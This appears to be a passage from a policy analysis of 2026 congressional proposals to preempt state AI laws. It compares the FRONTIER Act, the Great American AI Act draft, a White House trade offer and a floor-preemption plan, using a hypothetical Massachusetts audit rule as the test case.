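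Insurance risks vary by region, so a home insurer's model has to account for wildfires in California and hurricanes in Florida. Congress has left insurance regulation mainly to the states since 1945, and states disagree about what insurers may consider. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts, for example, bar auto insurers from using credit histories to set prices. An insurer that uses AI therefore already has to adjust its pricing to each state's law, and it would still have to do so under a national AI rule.

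Hiring software varies less by region. The same résumé screening tool works the same way in Denver and Dallas, though its effects can differ because the applicants do. A tool that marks down anyone with gaps between jobs would reject a larger share of applicants in a ski town, where many residents work only part of the year, than in a city with steady office jobs.

This difference in results does not require a different rule. A national law could require every employer to test its software on the kind of people who apply, and the ski town's employers would find the problem. The better reason for state hiring rules is that most of the harm and cost stay in the state, so legislators can experiment without imposing much on outsiders. Texas, which requires proof that a company meant to discriminate, and Connecticut, which encourages employers to test for bias, could provide a useful comparison.

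#### Catastrophic risk from a model sold nationwide

Catastrophic risk from AI hardly varies by region. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier developers, defines this risk without regard to where the victims live. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

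The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing the same main elements: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws would probably differ more if local conditions had driven them, so they do not suggest that the states see different risks.

California has one unusual local interest because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. Its officials can more easily meet the companies' staff and protect employees who report dangers. This helps the state investigate developers, but a company's location does not make its models more dangerous to Californians than to people in other states.

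The case for state frontier AI laws therefore rests mainly on states' ability to act faster than Congress, and less on their ability to test different rules. California's law was in force in 2026, when AI agents were breaking into outside systems, and there was no equivalent federal statute. That is a good reason to keep the state laws until Congress replaces them with something at least as strong, but not to want 50 permanent versions.

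### The case for one national rule

Businesses complain most about having to do the same work several times. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, leads the industry's side of the preemption fight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The complaint is plausible, but no known study measures what companies spend on complying with state AI laws.

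Without measurements, estimates of the problem's size depend on guesses about how many states will act and how much their rules will overlap. Suppose the first state's frontier law costs a developer $2 million a year, and each additional state adds $500,000 because the company can reuse most of its paperwork. Three states would cost $3 million a year, and 50 would cost $26.5 million. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, those costs would be 0.6 percent and 5.3 percent of revenue. These figures are invented, but they show why the current three laws may be tolerable even if 50 would not be.

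The burden on start-ups is a better argument against some laws than others. The heaviest duties in the three frontier laws apply only to large developers. But California's AB 2013 has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must also publish summaries of their training data, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) points out.

Large states can also end up making policy for everyone, especially when their laws change the product itself, because few developers can ignore their markets. Another California law, SB 942, requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their tools generate. A company might find it simplest to watermark everything, including images for users in states that chose not to require it. Those users' representatives would have had a vote on the rule if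 it had gone through Congress.

The best reason to want a federal law is that harms cross state borders. A state that declines to regulate a dangerous model leaves people in neighboring states exposed, and they have no vote there. This argument supports a strong national minimum, but not a ban on stricter state rules. Only the complaints about duplicate costs and large states' influence support a federal maximum, and they are weaker when the stricter rule costs little or leaves the product unchanged.

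### The proposals before Congress

A stricter state audit rule is a good test of the 2026 proposals because each would have to specify whether a state could go beyond a national standard. Suppose Massachusetts passes a law in 2027 requiring large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every six months, while federal law requires one a year or none.

#### Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft called the Trump America AI Act in March 2026. Although she had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, her draft would override at least some state AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

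It is unclear whether the Massachusetts rule would remain in force under the draft bill. National Law Review describes the draft as preempting state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which would seem to include safety audits. But Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm alert, says the draft explicitly permits states to pass laws with greater protections. A court would have to decide how the two provisions fit together.

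#### A three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. In a joint op-ed, they said one reason for it was the need for more uniform rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

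In return, the draft would set national rules requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, accept outside audits and hire a licensed organization to check continually whether their precautions were adequate. State attorneys general could help enforce these rules so that, in the words of Trahan's office, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure."

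According to Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws by turning their main requirements into national ones. It would preempt AB 2013 and part of SB 942, but preserve laws on how people use AI after its release and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, privacy and product liability.

It is less clear how the draft would have affected the frontier laws themselves. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override them. But Public Citizen read it as stopping states from both enforcing existing laws on model development and passing new ones, and development is much of what the frontier laws regulate.

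The Massachusetts rule would probably have to wait until the three-year freeze ended, because an audit of how a company trains and tests its models regulates development. The state might be able to audit products after release. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, the freeze would have ended in January 2030, unless Congress renewed it.

Three years is a long time in AI, and critics doubted that states would get enough in return. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." The Institute for Law & AI also opposed passing it as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step." In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence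 Act of 2026*, Trahan defended the draft as a chance to govern AI democratically before the country surrendered the future to private companies or foreign adversaries.

#### The White House's trade

Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating a different deal with key senators, described in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and pass three online safety measures. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to reduce certain harms to children, the NO FAKES Act would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized digital copies, and the third measure would require age verification. Blackburn led work on the text, and free speech groups objected to the package.

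The offer was politically clever because worry about child safety had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. But the two sides of the trade cover different subjects. Massachusetts would lose its audit rule for three years if the pause was as broad as reported, and none of the three measures would replace it with a federal audit. The offer does much more to address parents' worries about social media than state officials' worries about frontier models.

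A Senate draft that emerged in September offered more on safety and would also override state AI laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, its negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the bill the most likely vehicle for action that year but reported that senators disagreed about how far it should go.

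#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan replaced their nearly 300-page draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, presents it as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations."

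The bill has two main levels of oversight. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model.

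Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate businesses that use AI. Section 9 would therefore allow Colorado's rules for banks but block the Massachusetts audit rule. Unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date, so Massachusetts could not wait for it to lapse.

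The bill does not define "new." The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says section 9 would override future state laws. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that the existing California, New York and Illinois laws would be overridden too. It relies on the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which gives those three laws as examples of what the clause is "aimed at." Illinois' audit rule could be especially hard to classify. Pritzker signed it before the bill was introduced, but developers do not have to obtain audits until 2028, so they could argue that the obligation is new.

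Section 9's limits on states also protect anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to developers of models above a computing threshold. A federal official could raise that threshold but not lower it. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model below the threshold, only Congress could extend the federal duties to it, and no state could impose its own safety audit in the meantime.

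State attorneys general could still sue very large developers that broke the rules on outside verification, but they would normally have to notify the US Attorney General first. If the federal government sued over the same violation, the state would have to hold back while that case continued. An administration that disliked a state's lawsuit could therefore stall it by filing its own.

Advocates of stronger regulation preferred the new bill to the June draft but wanted changes. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would preempt state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since section 9 does not list that subject.

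#### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a plan to change the bill to floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under that change, Massachusetts could keep its six-month audits if they counted as more protective than the federal rule.

| Proposal | What would happen to the Massachusetts audit rule |
|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March | Unclear; the draft both preempts safety rules and permits stronger state laws |
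| Great American AI Act draft, June | Probably blocked for three years |
| White House trade, June | Probably blocked for three years, with no federal audit in exchange |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Blocked, with no end date |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | At risk; the draft would override state AI laws |
| Trahan's floor plan, November | Allowed if it counts as more protective |

The last row depends on who decides what "more protective" means, which Broadband Breakfast lists as unresolved. Suppose the Massachusetts law requires more frequent audits but covers only companies with over $500 million in revenue. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would face a federal audit but no state one. The state law would be stricter for some companies and weaker for others, so a judge comparing the laws as a whole might struggle to rank them.

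Comparing the state and federal rules one requirement at a time would be easier. The six-month audits would still apply to the companies that Massachusetts covers, and the federal rule would apply to the rest. Federal health privacy rules already leave "more stringent" state laws in force and define the term, so Congress has a model.

A federal minimum would help companies much less than the original bill, because they might still face different rules in every state that chose to exceed it. Companies want Congress to end that duplication. Congress could reduce the work by also setting common definitions and reporting forms, and letting states add requirements only on top of them. Massachusetts, for example, could then require a second audit each year, but on the same form as the first.
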